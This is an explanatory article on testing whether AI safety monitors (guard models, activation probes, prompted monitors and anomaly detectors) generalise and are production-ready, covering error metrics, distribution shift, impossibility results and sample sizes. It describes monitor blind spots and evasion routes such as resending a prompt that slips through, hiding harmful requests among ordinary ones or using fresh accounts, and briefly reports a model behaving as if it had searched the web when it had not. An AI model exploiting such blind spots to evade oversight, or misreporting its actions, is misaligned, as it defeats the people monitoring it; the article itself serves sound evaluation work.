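# Testing whether AI safety monitors and anomaly detectors generalise and are ready for production

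## What safety monitors and anomaly detectors do, and how they are scored

A safety monitor is a program that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs or internal activity and flags some of it for action. The monitored system is usually a large language model, which may be answering users in a chat window or running as an agent that repeatedly calls tools, such as a web browser or an email account, and reads the results. A flag can cut off a reply, delay an action, send the conversation to a human reviewer or just add an entry to a log.

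Developers add monitors because training a model to refuse harmful requests has not been enough. Users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past that training. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) give this weakness as their reason for turning to monitors at Google DeepMind. Every monitor has the three parts that Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) describe in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*: a view (how much of the record it reads), a cadence (how often it gives a score) and a function that turns what it reads into a score.

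### Four designs

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned (trained further on a narrower set of examples) to classify prompts or conversations as safe or unsafe. For *Llama Guard* (2023), an early example, Meta fine-tuned a general model with 7 billion parameters on a fairly small labelled dataset to judge both users' prompts and the replies to them against a taxonomy of risks. Some guards also have a middle class, "controversial", and name the category of harm (*SalamahBench*, 2026). A guard that checks outputs may wait for the complete reply, or it may score each token (a word or piece of a word) as it appears so that the operator can stop a reply partway.

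Running a guard means running another language model. According to *PGuard* (2026), a second large guard model can raise the cost of serving to 2.7 times what it was. Efficient designs greatly reduce the delay. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) scores replies token by token and needs 0.37 milliseconds per token per stream when one H100, a data-centre graphics chip, handles 64 replies at once.

A probe is much smaller. As a language model processes text it computes, at each of its layers, a long list of numbers for every token, and these are its activations. To build a probe, a developer runs labelled prompts through the watched model, saves the activations at one layer, often near the middle, and fits a small classifier that predicts the label from them. The simplest kind, the linear probe, computes

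score = (1/n) · Σⱼ w·xⱼ

where xⱼ stands for the activations at token j, n for the number of tokens and w for the weights that the developer fitted. The watched model has to compute its activations anyway, so the only extra work is this sum. Kramár and colleagues put the cost of their probes at less than a ten-thousandth of that of the language models they compared them with. The price is access: a company that rents a model through an interface that returns only text cannot build a probe for it.

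A prompted monitor needs no training. The operator writes instructions describing what to look for, appends the conversation, sends both to a general language model and takes the verdict from its answer. Pramod and colleagues ask for a suspicion score from 1 to 10 and average several answers. If the monitoring model is about as capable as the model it watches, the operator's bill can double, and it grows further when the monitor rereads the whole conversation after every message. Operators therefore often combine designs in a cascade, as *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) recommends, in which a probe scores everything and the more expensive language model reads only the cases where the probe's score is inconclusive.

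Anomaly detectors come from an older line of work and are used to detect card fraud, factory faults and network intrusion. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". The developer collects reference data, mostly unlabelled, and fits a model of what is normal in it. The less probable a new input is under that model, the higher its score. This method is attractive because it uses no examples of harm, which are unavailable for failures that have not happened yet.

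For language models, the unfamiliarity score can come from several places. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, work with four:

- perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the text a low probability;
- distance between the new activations and those of the reference data, commonly the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the reference data spreading more widely in some directions than in others;
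- disagreement among several separately trained models;
- the judgement of a language model that the developer has instruction-tuned for the purpose.

Measuring a distance on existing activations takes almost no extra compute, while perplexity requires a pass through a language model and an ensemble requires a pass through each of its members.

Guard models, probes and prompted monitors are all meant to detect whether a conversation is unsafe, while an anomaly detector detects only whether it is unfamiliar. If the detector's reference data are in English, a harmless chat in Swahili will score high. A dangerous request in ordinary English will score low if similar requests slipped into the reference data unnoticed. Counting a detector's flags as detections of harm therefore assumes that harmful conversations look stranger than everything else in the traffic. That is sometimes true, but it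 needs testing each time.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Each design produces a score, or a verdict that can be used as one. The monitor raises a flag when the score exceeds a threshold, which is often set by scoring a batch of safe conversations and picking the value that only 1% of them exceed. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also raises more false alarms.

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 safe and 100 unsafe conversations, and a monitor produces these counts:

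| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Safe | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of safe conversations that the monitor wrongly flags, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of unsafe conversations that it flags, here 60%, and the miss rate is the other 40%. Precision is the share of flags that are right. Of the 70 flagged conversations, 60 are unsafe, so precision is about 86%. Precision depends on the base rate, which is the share of conversations that are unsafe. This test set has one unsafe conversation for every ten safe ones, and the same monitor will have far lower precision on live traffic where the base rate is small.

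Two other common measures can mislead. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 95% in the example, but a monitor that never flagged anything would reach 91%. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.71. It changes with the mix of cases, as precision does, which is why Pramod and colleagues leave it out of their benchmark.

A monitor's false positive rate also depends on what counts as one case. If a monitor checks an agent ten times during a task, and each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm in the task is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) makes this point about agents in particular, because false alarms affect operators by interrupting tasks. Recall can also make a monitor look more useful than it is, because it ordinarily ignores timing and gives full credit for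 a flag raised after the agent has sent a stolen file.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a monitor ranks conversations without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area beneath it equals the chance that a random unsafe conversation scores higher than a random safe one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. Below 0.5, safe conversations tend to score higher than unsafe ones. This may be noise on a small test set, but on a large one it suggests that the signal the monitor relies on has the opposite relationship to harm in the new data. This can happen when the monitor has learnt a shortcut, a feature such as formatting that predicted the label in training for reasons unrelated to harm. For an anomaly detector,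 an AUROC below 0.5 means that the unsafe cases resemble the reference data more closely than the safe ones do. Reversing the scores would turn an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7, but knowing that they need reversing requires labels.

A monitor can have a high AUROC but recall too low to be useful at a strict threshold. For example, if 20 of the same 1,000 safe conversations score above all 100 unsafe ones, and the other 980 score below them, the AUROC is 0.98. A 1% false positive rate allows ten false alarms. All ten come from those 20 safe conversations, so recall is zero. A second monitor might score 60 of the unsafe conversations above every safe one and scatter the other 40 at random among the safe ones. Its AUROC is only 0.80, but it catches about 60% of the unsafe conversations at the same false positive rate.

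AUROC averages over all pairs of positive and negative cases, but operators run monitors at low false positive rates. Rates from 0 to 1% take up only a hundredth of the curve's width. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) computes the area on a logarithmic scale between false positive rates of 0.1% and 10%, which gives more weight to the low rates. Recall at a stated false positive rate is simpler, and it is the number an operator needs before switching a monitor on.

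### Kinds of distribution shift

All these rates depend on the data used to measure them. Data from the same source as the training data are in-distribution, data from a different source are out-of-distribution, and distribution shift is any difference between the data used to develop a monitor and the data it receives in use. *Shift Happens* (2021) gives the standard formal definition, a change in the joint probability of inputs and labels, and names three main forms. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right label for any given input stays the same. In prior probability shift, the proportion of each class changes, but each class looks the same as before. In concept shift, the relation between input and label changes. Covariate shift can cause errors even though the right labels stay the same, because a classifier that only approximates them may be least accurate on the new inputs.

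These seldom occur in pure form in live traffic, so it is easier to base tests on what has happened in the world. Often the input takes a new form, such as another language, much longer documents, or tool calls instead of chat. Length alone can make a linear probe miss harmful content. If a 20-token harmful instruction sits in a 20,000-token code repository, the probe's averaging gives the instruction a thousandth of the total weight, and the rest of the repository largely determines the score.

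The users may change too. Suppose security firms start using a model that had mostly served students. Their legitimate questions about breaking into systems look much like an attacker's, so the false positive rate rises. If only the proportion of unsafe requests changes, and safe and unsafe requests each look the same as before, recall and the false positive rate stay the same but precision changes.

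New kinds of failure are harder to detect. Feng and colleagues give the example of a guard model whose training data contain only successful function calls (requests from the model to outside software), all labelled "safe". In use, a call fails and the assistant tells the user that it worked. The guard labels the conversation safe because it has learnt that conversations with function calls are safe. An anomaly detector might flag this conversation because the error message is unfamiliar.

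Updates to the watched model can also affect a monitor. Duan (2026) explains in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* that a probe reads the internal geometry of one checkpoint, a single saved version of a model's weights. Further training can move the direction the probe depends on, even when users notice no difference. Guards that read text transfer between models more easily, though a new version may still write in ways the guard's training data did not cover.

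Finally, the operator may change the policy. If a company starts allowing detailed questions about drug doses, the conversations look the same as before but the correct labels change, which is called concept shift. The operator can update a prompted monitor by editing its instructions. Guard models often stay close to the taxonomy they were trained on, and a probe must be refitted on new labels. An anomaly detector's scores will not change, because the inputs are the same.

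### Generalisation and production readiness

A monitor generalises when its scores still work on data unlike the data used to build it. Its ranking can generalise even when its threshold does not. If every score rises by the same amount on long documents, their ranking and AUROC stay the same, but many safe conversations now cross the old threshold.

A monitor is ready for production when there is evidence that the whole system will meet stated limits on error, cost and reliability on live traffic. *The ML Test Score*, a Google rubric for machine-learning systems by Breck, Cai and colleagues, notes that production raises problems that even large offline experiments do not. For safety monitors, many of these problems are mundane. A guard that must finish before the model begins its reply typically has less than 50 milliseconds, according to *COGNIT-Guard* (2026). *Persona Guardrail* (2026)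 lists the need for engineers to observe, maintain and adapt a guard while the product around it changes. It also describes a cap on how much text the guard takes in, which limits the worst delays but requires a decision about how to handle longer inputs. Someone also has to review the flags, and if a monitor wrongly flags 1% of the safe traffic on a busy service, reviewers may be unable to keep up.

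A monitor that generalises is not necessarily ready for production, or vice versa. A prompted monitor may keep its recall across twenty languages but take three seconds per message, which is too slow for a voice assistant. A small probe on an internal tool with one language, one policy and a frozen model may be ready for that job even if no one has shown that it works anywhere else.

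## Stating the claim, and the limits on universal coverage

Vendors and researchers often describe a monitor with a slogan such as "detects all jailbreaks". Nobody can test that sentence, because it leaves open what would count as a failure. A testable claim fits a template with seven blanks:

*The monitor flags [behaviours] in [traffic] on [watched model], with at least [recall] at no more than [false positive rate], at [cost], until [date or event].*

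For a chat service, a vendor might replace the slogan with the entries below. The figures are only illustrative.

| Blank | What the slogan leaves open | A testable entry |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviours | Which harms, and whether a failed attempt counts | The model gives usable instructions for malware or weapons after role-play, encoded text or persuasion over several messages |
| Traffic | Languages, lengths, chat or agents | English and Spanish chats of up to 8,000 tokens |
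| Watched model | Which model and version | The March release, with the operator's current instructions |
| Recall and false positive rate | Both numbers | At least 90% for each technique, with flags on at most 0.5% of safe conversations |
| Cost | Delay, computing and review | At most 40 milliseconds of delay per message, and work for two reviewers |
| Until when | Any end date | Until the developer updates the model or the operator changes the policy, and six months at most |

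Both error rates must come from the same threshold, which the tester fixes before the test. The claim also needs the words "for each technique", because a monitor that completely misses one of ten equally common techniques can still have an average recall of 90%.

Vendors can also raise recall by choosing what to count. A test that counts every jailbreak attempt may consist mostly of old, widely copied prompts that the model refuses and that are usually easy to recognise, while the operator cares about the few attempts that work.

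The entry for traffic can change the result more than any other. The *Interpol review of detection of AI-generated image and video deepfakes, 2022-2025* reports that the best detectors are nearly perfect on images from familiar generators, but between 70% and 100% accurate on images from generators not seen in training. The claim "Detects deepfakes with 99% accuracy" could therefore be true of familiar generators and badly wrong about next year's. The blanks are equally useful for assessing other people's published claims.

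### Why nobody can fill in "universal"

A universal claim puts "any" in the blanks for behaviours and traffic. A short argument shows what this would require.

1. At a fixed threshold, a monitor divides all possible inputs into those it flags and those it lets through.
2. A usable monitor lets most safe traffic through. If its false positive rate is 1%, the unflagged region contains 99% of the safe traffic, along with everything else that scores below the threshold.
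3. Suppose a source produces unsafe inputs that all lie in the unflagged region. The monitor flags none of them, so its recall on that source is zero.
4. Universal coverage therefore requires an unflagged region that contains no unsafe input at all.

A single known miss refutes the claim. An attacker who finds one prompt that gets through can send it a thousand times, and the monitor's recall on that attacker's traffic is then zero, whatever it was on the test set. A perfect test score does not establish the claim, because the test covers only the sources that someone thought to sample. Adding a second monitor may shrink the set of inputs that go unflagged, but the two together must still let most safe traffic through.

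*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves a related result, that no anomaly detector is guaranteed to do better than guessing on every source of abnormal inputs, even if its developer knows the distribution of normal data exactly. This is because a detector reduces each input to a score, and many different inputs share a score. Suppose a detector scores prompts by their probability in normal traffic, and 100 prompts are equally probable, ten of them harmful. A source could send those ten prompts ten times as often, never send the other 90, and otherwise match normal traffic. Its scores would have exactly the same distribution as those of normal traffic, so the detector would flag its inputs at the false positive rate, which is no better than guessing.

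The proof requires only that at least two inputs share a score. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) restates it with two unfamiliar sources that both produce the same distribution of scores as normal data, so the detector cannot distinguish them from normal data or from each other.

These arguments prove that blind spots exist but don't show how much real traffic falls into them. A monitor with a blind spot may still be very useful. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers must specify which unfamiliar sources matter before they can compare detectors, which amounts to filling in the blanks in the claim.

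### Errors that no monitor can avoid

Some errors would remain even if the developer knew everything about safe and unsafe traffic. A security tester and a criminal may send the same question word for word. A monitor that reads only the question must give both the same verdict, which will be wrong for one of them.

The size of this problem depends on the total variation distance (TV) between the safe and unsafe sources. Each source has some probability of producing an input in a given set, and TV is the largest difference between those two probabilities across all sets. It is 0 when the sources are identical and 1 when they never produce the same input.

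The inputs that a monitor flags form one such set. Unsafe inputs fall into it at a rate equal to the monitor's recall, and safe inputs at a rate equal to its false positive rate. Hence

recall − false positive rate ≤ TV

If the test has equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases, the average error is half the sum of the miss rate and the false positive rate:

average error = ½ · [(1 − recall) + false positive rate] ≥ (1 − TV)/2

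Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University give this as the exact minimum, so the best possible test reaches it. When TV is 0.8, the lowest possible average error is 10%, so even an ideal monitor would make about 100 mistakes on 500 safe and 500 unsafe cases.

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) applies the same inequality to telling machine-written text from human text. It also gives an upper limit for AUROC of ½ + TV − TV²/2. When TV is 0.8, this limit is 0.98, but the first inequality caps recall at 81% for a false positive rate of 1%, so a monitor would miss at least 19% of unsafe cases. The cap on recall applies at any base rate, whereas the minimum average error holds only for equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases.

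When the TV is low, a monitor can still improve its detection by reading more samples. Chakraborty and colleagues consider a social network account run by either a person or a bot. If the TV for a single post is 0.1, no detector that reads only one post can exceed an AUROC of about 0.6. But if the detector reads n independent posts from the account, the TV between a person's n posts and a bot's n posts approaches 1 exponentially as n grows. The number of posts needed for a given AUROC is roughly proportional to 1/TV², where TV is the single-post value, so halving that value quadruples the number of posts needed.

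This is a reason for a safety monitor to score a user's whole history as well as single messages. But the calculation assumes that all the messages come from the same kind of source. An attacker can hide one harmful request among fifty ordinary ones or open a new account for each attempt. Pooling messages also delays the flag, perhaps until after the harm is done.

Nobody can compute TV for real conversations. A test gives only a lower estimate, because TV is at least as large as any monitor's recall minus its false positive rate. The bound still helps question a claim of near-zero error. A vendor making that claim should be able to explain why safe and unsafe users almost never send the same thing, given what the monitor reads.

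### Learning from normal data alone

The developer of an anomaly detector has a harder problem because there are no unsafe examples to learn from. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) work out when learning can succeed without them. They define a domain as a source of familiar data and a source of unfamiliar data, mixed in some proportion. The developer has a set of possible domains but does not know which one is real, and receives n examples, all familiar. A training algorithm uses these examples to choose one rule from a set of candidates. A rule's risk is its expected error on the mixture.

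Detection is learnable if a single algorithm satisfies

expected value of (risk of the chosen rule − lowest risk of any candidate) ≤ ε(n)

for every possible domain, where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. The same algorithm and the same ε(n) must work for every unfamiliar source that the developer has allowed for. This comes close to what people mean when they call a detector universal.

Fang and colleagues then derive a condition that must hold in every possible domain. Let α be the unknown share of unfamiliar data. For every value of α,

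lowest risk on the mixture = (1 − α) · lowest risk on familiar data + α · lowest risk on unfamiliar data

The condition therefore requires one rule to do as well on the mixture as two specialised rules would do separately. This fails when the familiar and unfamiliar sources overlap. Suppose the familiar source produces inputs A and B equally often, and the unfamiliar source produces B and C equally often. A rule that never flags makes no errors on familiar data, and a rule that always flags makes none on unfamiliar data, so the right-hand side is zero. But a single rule must either flag B or let it through, so on an equal mixture it will be wrong at least 25% of the time. The overlap bound gives the same figure, since TV here is 0.5.

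The impossibility theorems follow from this condition. If every domain is possible, detection is not learnable for any set of candidate rules in which at least two disagree about what to flag. Even if overlap is ruled out, detection remains unlearnable when the candidates have a finite VC dimension, at least one of them flags each input, and there is no limit on how many inputs a rule may accept as familiar. VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the candidates can label in every possible way. A finite value normally guarantees that ordinary supervised learning will work, and common neural networks have one. Fang and colleagues prove similar theorems for AUROC, so the difficulty is not just in choosing the threshold.

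They also find several conditions under which detection is learnable:

- The set of possible inputs is finite, familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, and the network is large enough.
- There are finitely many possible familiar sources in a bounded space, and for each of them one rule is nearly the best both on that source and on every unfamiliar source that may accompany it.
- Some candidate rule makes no errors, and the data spread over a region of finite size with a density that stays between known limits.
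- Unfamiliar inputs always lie more than a fixed distance from familiar ones, and the space of inputs is closed and bounded.

Text prompts of a given length satisfy the finite-input condition, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different prompts of just 20 tokens. If any prompt missing from the training data might be unfamiliar, the developer must collect nearly everything that normal users send. This is possible when users choose from a menu of commands, but not in open conversation.

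Fang and colleagues conclude that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm". Their theorems cover detectors that learn only from familiar data. Guard models and probes also learn from labelled examples of harm, so the theorems do not apply to them directly, but their developers face a similar problem with kinds of harm missing from the labelled data.

Practical detectors often do better than these theorems suggest. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) offer a possible explanation in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They use the term "uniform learnability" for the definition above, which requires a number of examples that the developer can fix in advance for all domains. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm must still be able to reach any target error, but the number of examples may depend on the domain.

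The weaker requirement does not help if the developer knows only that familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri show that no learning rule can then guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) in every domain. If 10% of the data is unfamiliar (α = 0.1), this bound is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error of a detector that never flags anything.

Detection becomes non-uniformly learnable if every unfamiliar input lies more than a distance τ from all familiar ones and the developer knows τ. The detector can then draw a ball of radius τ around each training example, accept whatever falls inside a ball and flag the rest. No unfamiliar input can fall inside a ball, so the detector misses none. At first it also flags many familiar inputs, but these false alarms decline as more examples fill in the familiar region.

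If a developer knows the gap but not the width of the familiar region, the problem is not uniformly learnable, because the region may be too large for any fixed number of examples to cover. A known limit on the width makes it uniformly learnable. Without that limit, the developer can in practice keep collecting data until the false positive rate on a fresh familiar batch is low enough, but cannot promise beforehand that 10,000 conversations will suffice.

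Garov and Chaudhuri also obtain positive results for sources that do not overlap but have no fixed gap between them, if the density of either the familiar or the unfamiliar data cannot change faster than a known rate. Knowing only that the familiar region is convex (without dents or holes) is not enough in two or more dimensions.

### What restrictions on the traffic can rescue

As a vendor may point out, no real application meets every possible input, and all the positive results above depend on some restriction of this kind. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) requires such assumptions to hold at least approximately in the real problem and to be strong enough to improve the results. "Our customers are businesses" may well be true, but it gives a detector almost no information about what an unsafe conversation looks like.

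| Restriction | Claim it can support | Who must show that it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Users can send only items from a short, fixed list | The detector flags everything off the list | The operator, by enforcing the list in software |
| Unsafe cases belong to named types | A stated recall on each type | The vendor, with test cases of each type; the operator, by checking that these types cover the important risks |
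| Unfamiliar inputs lie beyond a known distance from familiar ones | The detector finds all of them, after an unknown amount of familiar data | The developer, by measuring distances in the representation that the detector uses |
| The same gap, and a familiar region of known width | The same, with a number of examples fixed in advance | The developer for the gap; the operator for the width of its own traffic |
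| All messages from one account are of one kind | Better detection of bad accounts than of single bad messages | The operator, who must be able to link accounts |

Whoever relies on a restriction should have to show that it holds. A vendor can test named types of harm before selling the monitor, but only the operator can examine the operator's traffic. The evidence for different restrictions also varies in strength. Software can enforce a list of permitted commands, so that restriction will continue to hold. But the developer has only observed a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs in a sample. New samples can refute the gap but never prove it, and attackers have a strong incentive to look for harmful requests that resemble ordinary ones. Even if the gap holds, it supports only a claim to detect unfamiliar inputs.

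*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that a detector still needs assumptions when it adjusts itself to live traffic without labels. If 1% of a service's traffic starts to look different, the new traffic might come from harmless customers with a new habit, or it might be the anomalies that the detector is there to find. Without labels, the data are the same in either case, so the detector must react in the same way. If it flags the new traffic, it exceeds its guaranteed false positive rate when that traffic is harmless, and if it lets the traffic through, it misses any real anomalies.

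The paper also gives a worst-case ceiling on the share of its detection power that such a detector can keep while honouring the guarantee:

κ = α / (π + α(1 − π))

In this formula, α is the guaranteed false positive rate and π is the share of anomalies in the traffic. The ceiling is about 50% when both are 1%, and falls to about 17% if π rises to 5%. A vendor who promises both full power and a guaranteed false positive rate must therefore supply labels or make an extra assumption, and should state any such assumption in the claim.

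### Unusual is not the same as unsafe

An anomaly detector can fail to detect harm in two ways. Its score may be a poor measure of how unusual an input is, and unusual inputs may not be the harmful ones.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect pictures of dogs from the Mahalanobis distance between activations. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had not required the classifier to tell cats from dogs, so it had not learnt the features that separate them, and its activations for the two overlapped heavily. Methods that rely on the classifier's uncertainty have a different problem, because a classifier can be unsure about an ambiguous picture from a familiar class and quite confident about an object from a class it was not trained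 on.

In larger classifiers, Li and colleagues found that keeping only the directions in activation space that best revealed a particular set of unfamiliar images raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. In one of the models, though, keeping the best directions for one set made detection worse on the others. A developer without examples of a future failure cannot know which directions to keep.

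Models that estimate the probability of an input directly can also be wrong about which inputs are unusual. Zhang and colleagues describe models trained on pictures of clothing that assign higher probabilities to handwritten digits than to clothing. They attribute this to estimation error, since a digit is unlikely to appear in a collection of clothing pictures.

Even a detector that measured unusualness perfectly could misjudge which conversations are unsafe. Let p(x) be the probability of a conversation x in safe traffic and q(x) its probability in unsafe traffic. The best score for separating safe from unsafe conversations is the ratio p(x)/q(x), where a low ratio suggests harm. An anomaly detector estimates only p(x), so it ranks conversations as if q(x) were the same for all of them.

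A request to write an urgent email from a bank asking customers to confirm their details might account for one safe conversation in 1,000, because banks do send such emails, and one unsafe conversation in ten. The ratio of the safe frequency to the unsafe one is 0.01, which strongly suggests fraud. A question about medieval Georgian grammar might account for one safe conversation in a million and one unsafe conversation in a billion. Its ratio is 1,000, so it is almost certainly harmless. An anomaly detector still gives the grammar question the higher score because it is rarer in safe traffic, so any threshold low enough to catch the bank email will also flag the grammar question. How many such false alarms an operator gets has to be measured.

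A better model of normal traffic will not necessarily correct this. Zhang and colleagues prove that when familiar and unfamiliar data overlap, a wrong model of the familiar data can detect the unfamiliar data better than a perfect one, because the wrong model's errors may happen to bring its scores closer to the ratio. The accurate entry under "behaviours" for an anomaly detector is therefore "inputs unlike the reference data". To write "harmful conversations" instead, a vendor needs a recall figure from labelled harmful conversations.

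## How many test cases are needed, and how many false alarms to expect

Precision depends on the base rate, so a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate can still produce almost nothing but false alarms. If a chat service has 10 million conversations a day and 1 in 100,000 is unsafe, the monitor catches 90 of the 100 unsafe conversations each day but also flags about 100,000 safe ones. A reviewer would have to read roughly 1,100 flagged conversations to find each unsafe one.

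### Precision from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the precision for any combination of rates. Let π be the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate. A share πr of all traffic is both unsafe and flagged, and a share (1 − π)f is safe but flagged anyway. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

For the service above, πr is 0.000009 and (1 − π)f is about 0.01, so precision is about 0.09%. The table shows results for lower false positive rates, assuming recall stays at 90% and one reviewer can read 100 flags a day.

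| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.09% | 1,001 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.9% | 101 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 8% | 11 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 47% | 2 |

In practice a stricter threshold also lowers recall, so the last rows are optimistic. For half of the flags to be right, the false positive rate f must fall to about πr, which here means one false alarm per 111,000 safe conversations. Better recall barely improves precision. At a 1% false positive rate, catching every unsafe conversation would raise precision only from 0.09% to 0.10%.

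This problem arose in computer security long before it arose with language models. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) considers a small network that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, it raises 100 false alarms a day and only about 2% of its alarms are real. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of judging a test by its accuracy and forgetting how rare the condition is.

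Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. By that standard, the anomaly detectors he reviewed had false alarm rates at least ten times too high.

### How rare unsafe conversations are

A base rate of 1 in 100,000 is realistic for some harms. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used automated graders to measure how often OpenAI's models produced disallowed content in ChatGPT. For GPT-5.4, the rates per 100,000 replies were 110 for sexual content, 4.6 for extremism and 3.7 for self-harm. These rates count only replies that contained disallowed content, so a monitor that looks for users' attempts to get it would probably find more.

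The rates also change between models. Extremism rose from 0.8 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4. For a monitor with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.01%, precision would have risen from about 7% to 29%.

An operator can try to forecast base rates before a release. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the failures. Most forecasts came within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The worst forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, compared with a measured rate of 35.2, for a failure in which the model used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Staffing plans should therefore cover a range of base rates.

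### Letting review capacity set the threshold

If reviewers can read C flags a day, the highest false positive rate the operator can afford is

f = (C − true catches) / number of safe conversations

If the service above can review 500 alerts and 90 of them are true catches, at most 410 can be false alarms, which is a false-positive rate of 0.0041%. The operator should first find the threshold that gives this rate, then measure recall at that threshold.

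When reviewers can't read every flag, reading a random sample usually finds fewer unsafe conversations than raising the threshold. Suppose a monitor has 90% recall at a false positive rate of 0.01%, but 60% at 0.004%, and reviewers can read 500 flags a day. The looser threshold produces 1,090 flags a day, and a random 500 of them include about 41 unsafe conversations. The stricter threshold produces 460 flags, so reviewers can read them all and find 60 unsafe conversations. Reading the highest-scoring flags first has much the same effect as raising the threshold.

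This calculation applies when people review every flag. If a flag cuts off the reply automatically, the limit is how many customers the operator is willing to interrupt. Some developers combine false alarms and missed detections into one weighted score, as Google DeepMind did for its Gemini probes.

Setting a threshold for such low false-alarm rates takes a lot of data. With 10,000 safe conversations, a threshold that flags 0.01% of them depends on the one with the highest score. With 100,000, it depends on the ten with the highest scores, which is still few. The tester then needs a fresh set of safe conversations to measure the false-alarm rate, because the threshold was fitted to the first set.

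### Sample sizes when the monitor makes no errors

If a monitor's true recall is r, the chance that it catches n independent unsafe cases in a row is rⁿ. With 99% recall, the chance of catching 299 in a row is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. A tester whose monitor catches all 299 cases can therefore claim recall of at least 99% at 95% confidence. The 95% confidence means that a monitor with recall below 99% would pass the test less than 5% of the time, not that there is a 95% chance that this monitor's recall is above 99%.

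For any target recall r, the number of cases needed is

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln r

The same formula works for false positives if r stands for the share of safe cases that the monitor correctly passes.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Cases needed with no errors |
|---|---|
| Recall of at least 90% | 29 unsafe |
| Recall of at least 99% | 299 unsafe |
| Recall of at least 99.9% | 2,995 unsafe |
| False positive rate below 1% | 299 safe |
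| False positive rate below 0.01% | 29,956 safe |

If a monitor makes no errors on n test cases, the result supports an error rate below roughly 3/n. Catching all 100 jailbreaks in a test therefore supports a claim of only about 97% recall.

Safe cases are fairly easy to collect. A random sample of 30,000 live conversations from the example service would probably contain no unsafe ones, and the tester only has to read the ones the monitor flags. Unsafe cases are much harder to collect, because someone would have to read about 30 million live conversations to find 299 of them. Testers therefore write unsafe cases themselves or take them from published collections, and these cases may look quite unlike the attacks the service will receive.

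The safe sample must also be new. In a large intrusion-detection trial for the US defence research agency DARPA, detection rates fell sharply on attacks the developers had not seen, without a matching rise in false alarm rates. Axelsson suspected that false alarms did not rise to match because the trial changed the attacks between training and test but not the kind of background traffic.

### Exact intervals when errors do occur

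A test that allows no errors is hard to pass, even for a good monitor. A monitor with a true recall of 99.5% exceeds the 99% target but has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without a miss. Testers should therefore plan for some errors.

If a monitor misses k of n cases, the exact binomial method, also called the Clopper–Pearson method, asks how high the true miss rate could be before k or fewer misses became unlikely. The upper limit p is the value that solves

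Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. With k = 0 this reduces to the formula above. Statistical software can solve it for other values. To support recall of at least 99%, a tester needs 473 cases if there is one miss, 628 if there are two and 1,049 if there are five. The 99.5% monitor has about a 57% chance of passing a test with 1,049 cases and up to five misses, so the larger test is much fairer to it. The tester must choose the size in advance. Adding cases after each miss until the result looks acceptable raises the chance of passing a bad monitor.

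An interval with both a lower and an upper limit is more useful for planning. In the small test used earlier to define the error rates, a monitor caught 60 of 100 unsafe conversations and wrongly flagged 10 of 1,000 safe ones. The exact 95% intervals are 50% to 70% for recall and 0.5% to 1.8% for the false positive rate. At 10 million conversations a day, a false positive rate in that range would produce about 48,000 to 183,000 false alarms daily.

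The usual textbook formula for a confidence interval, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors, fails when errors are rare. If ten tests produce no errors, the calculated standard error is zero, so the interval has no width and wrongly implies that the true error rate is known to be exactly zero.

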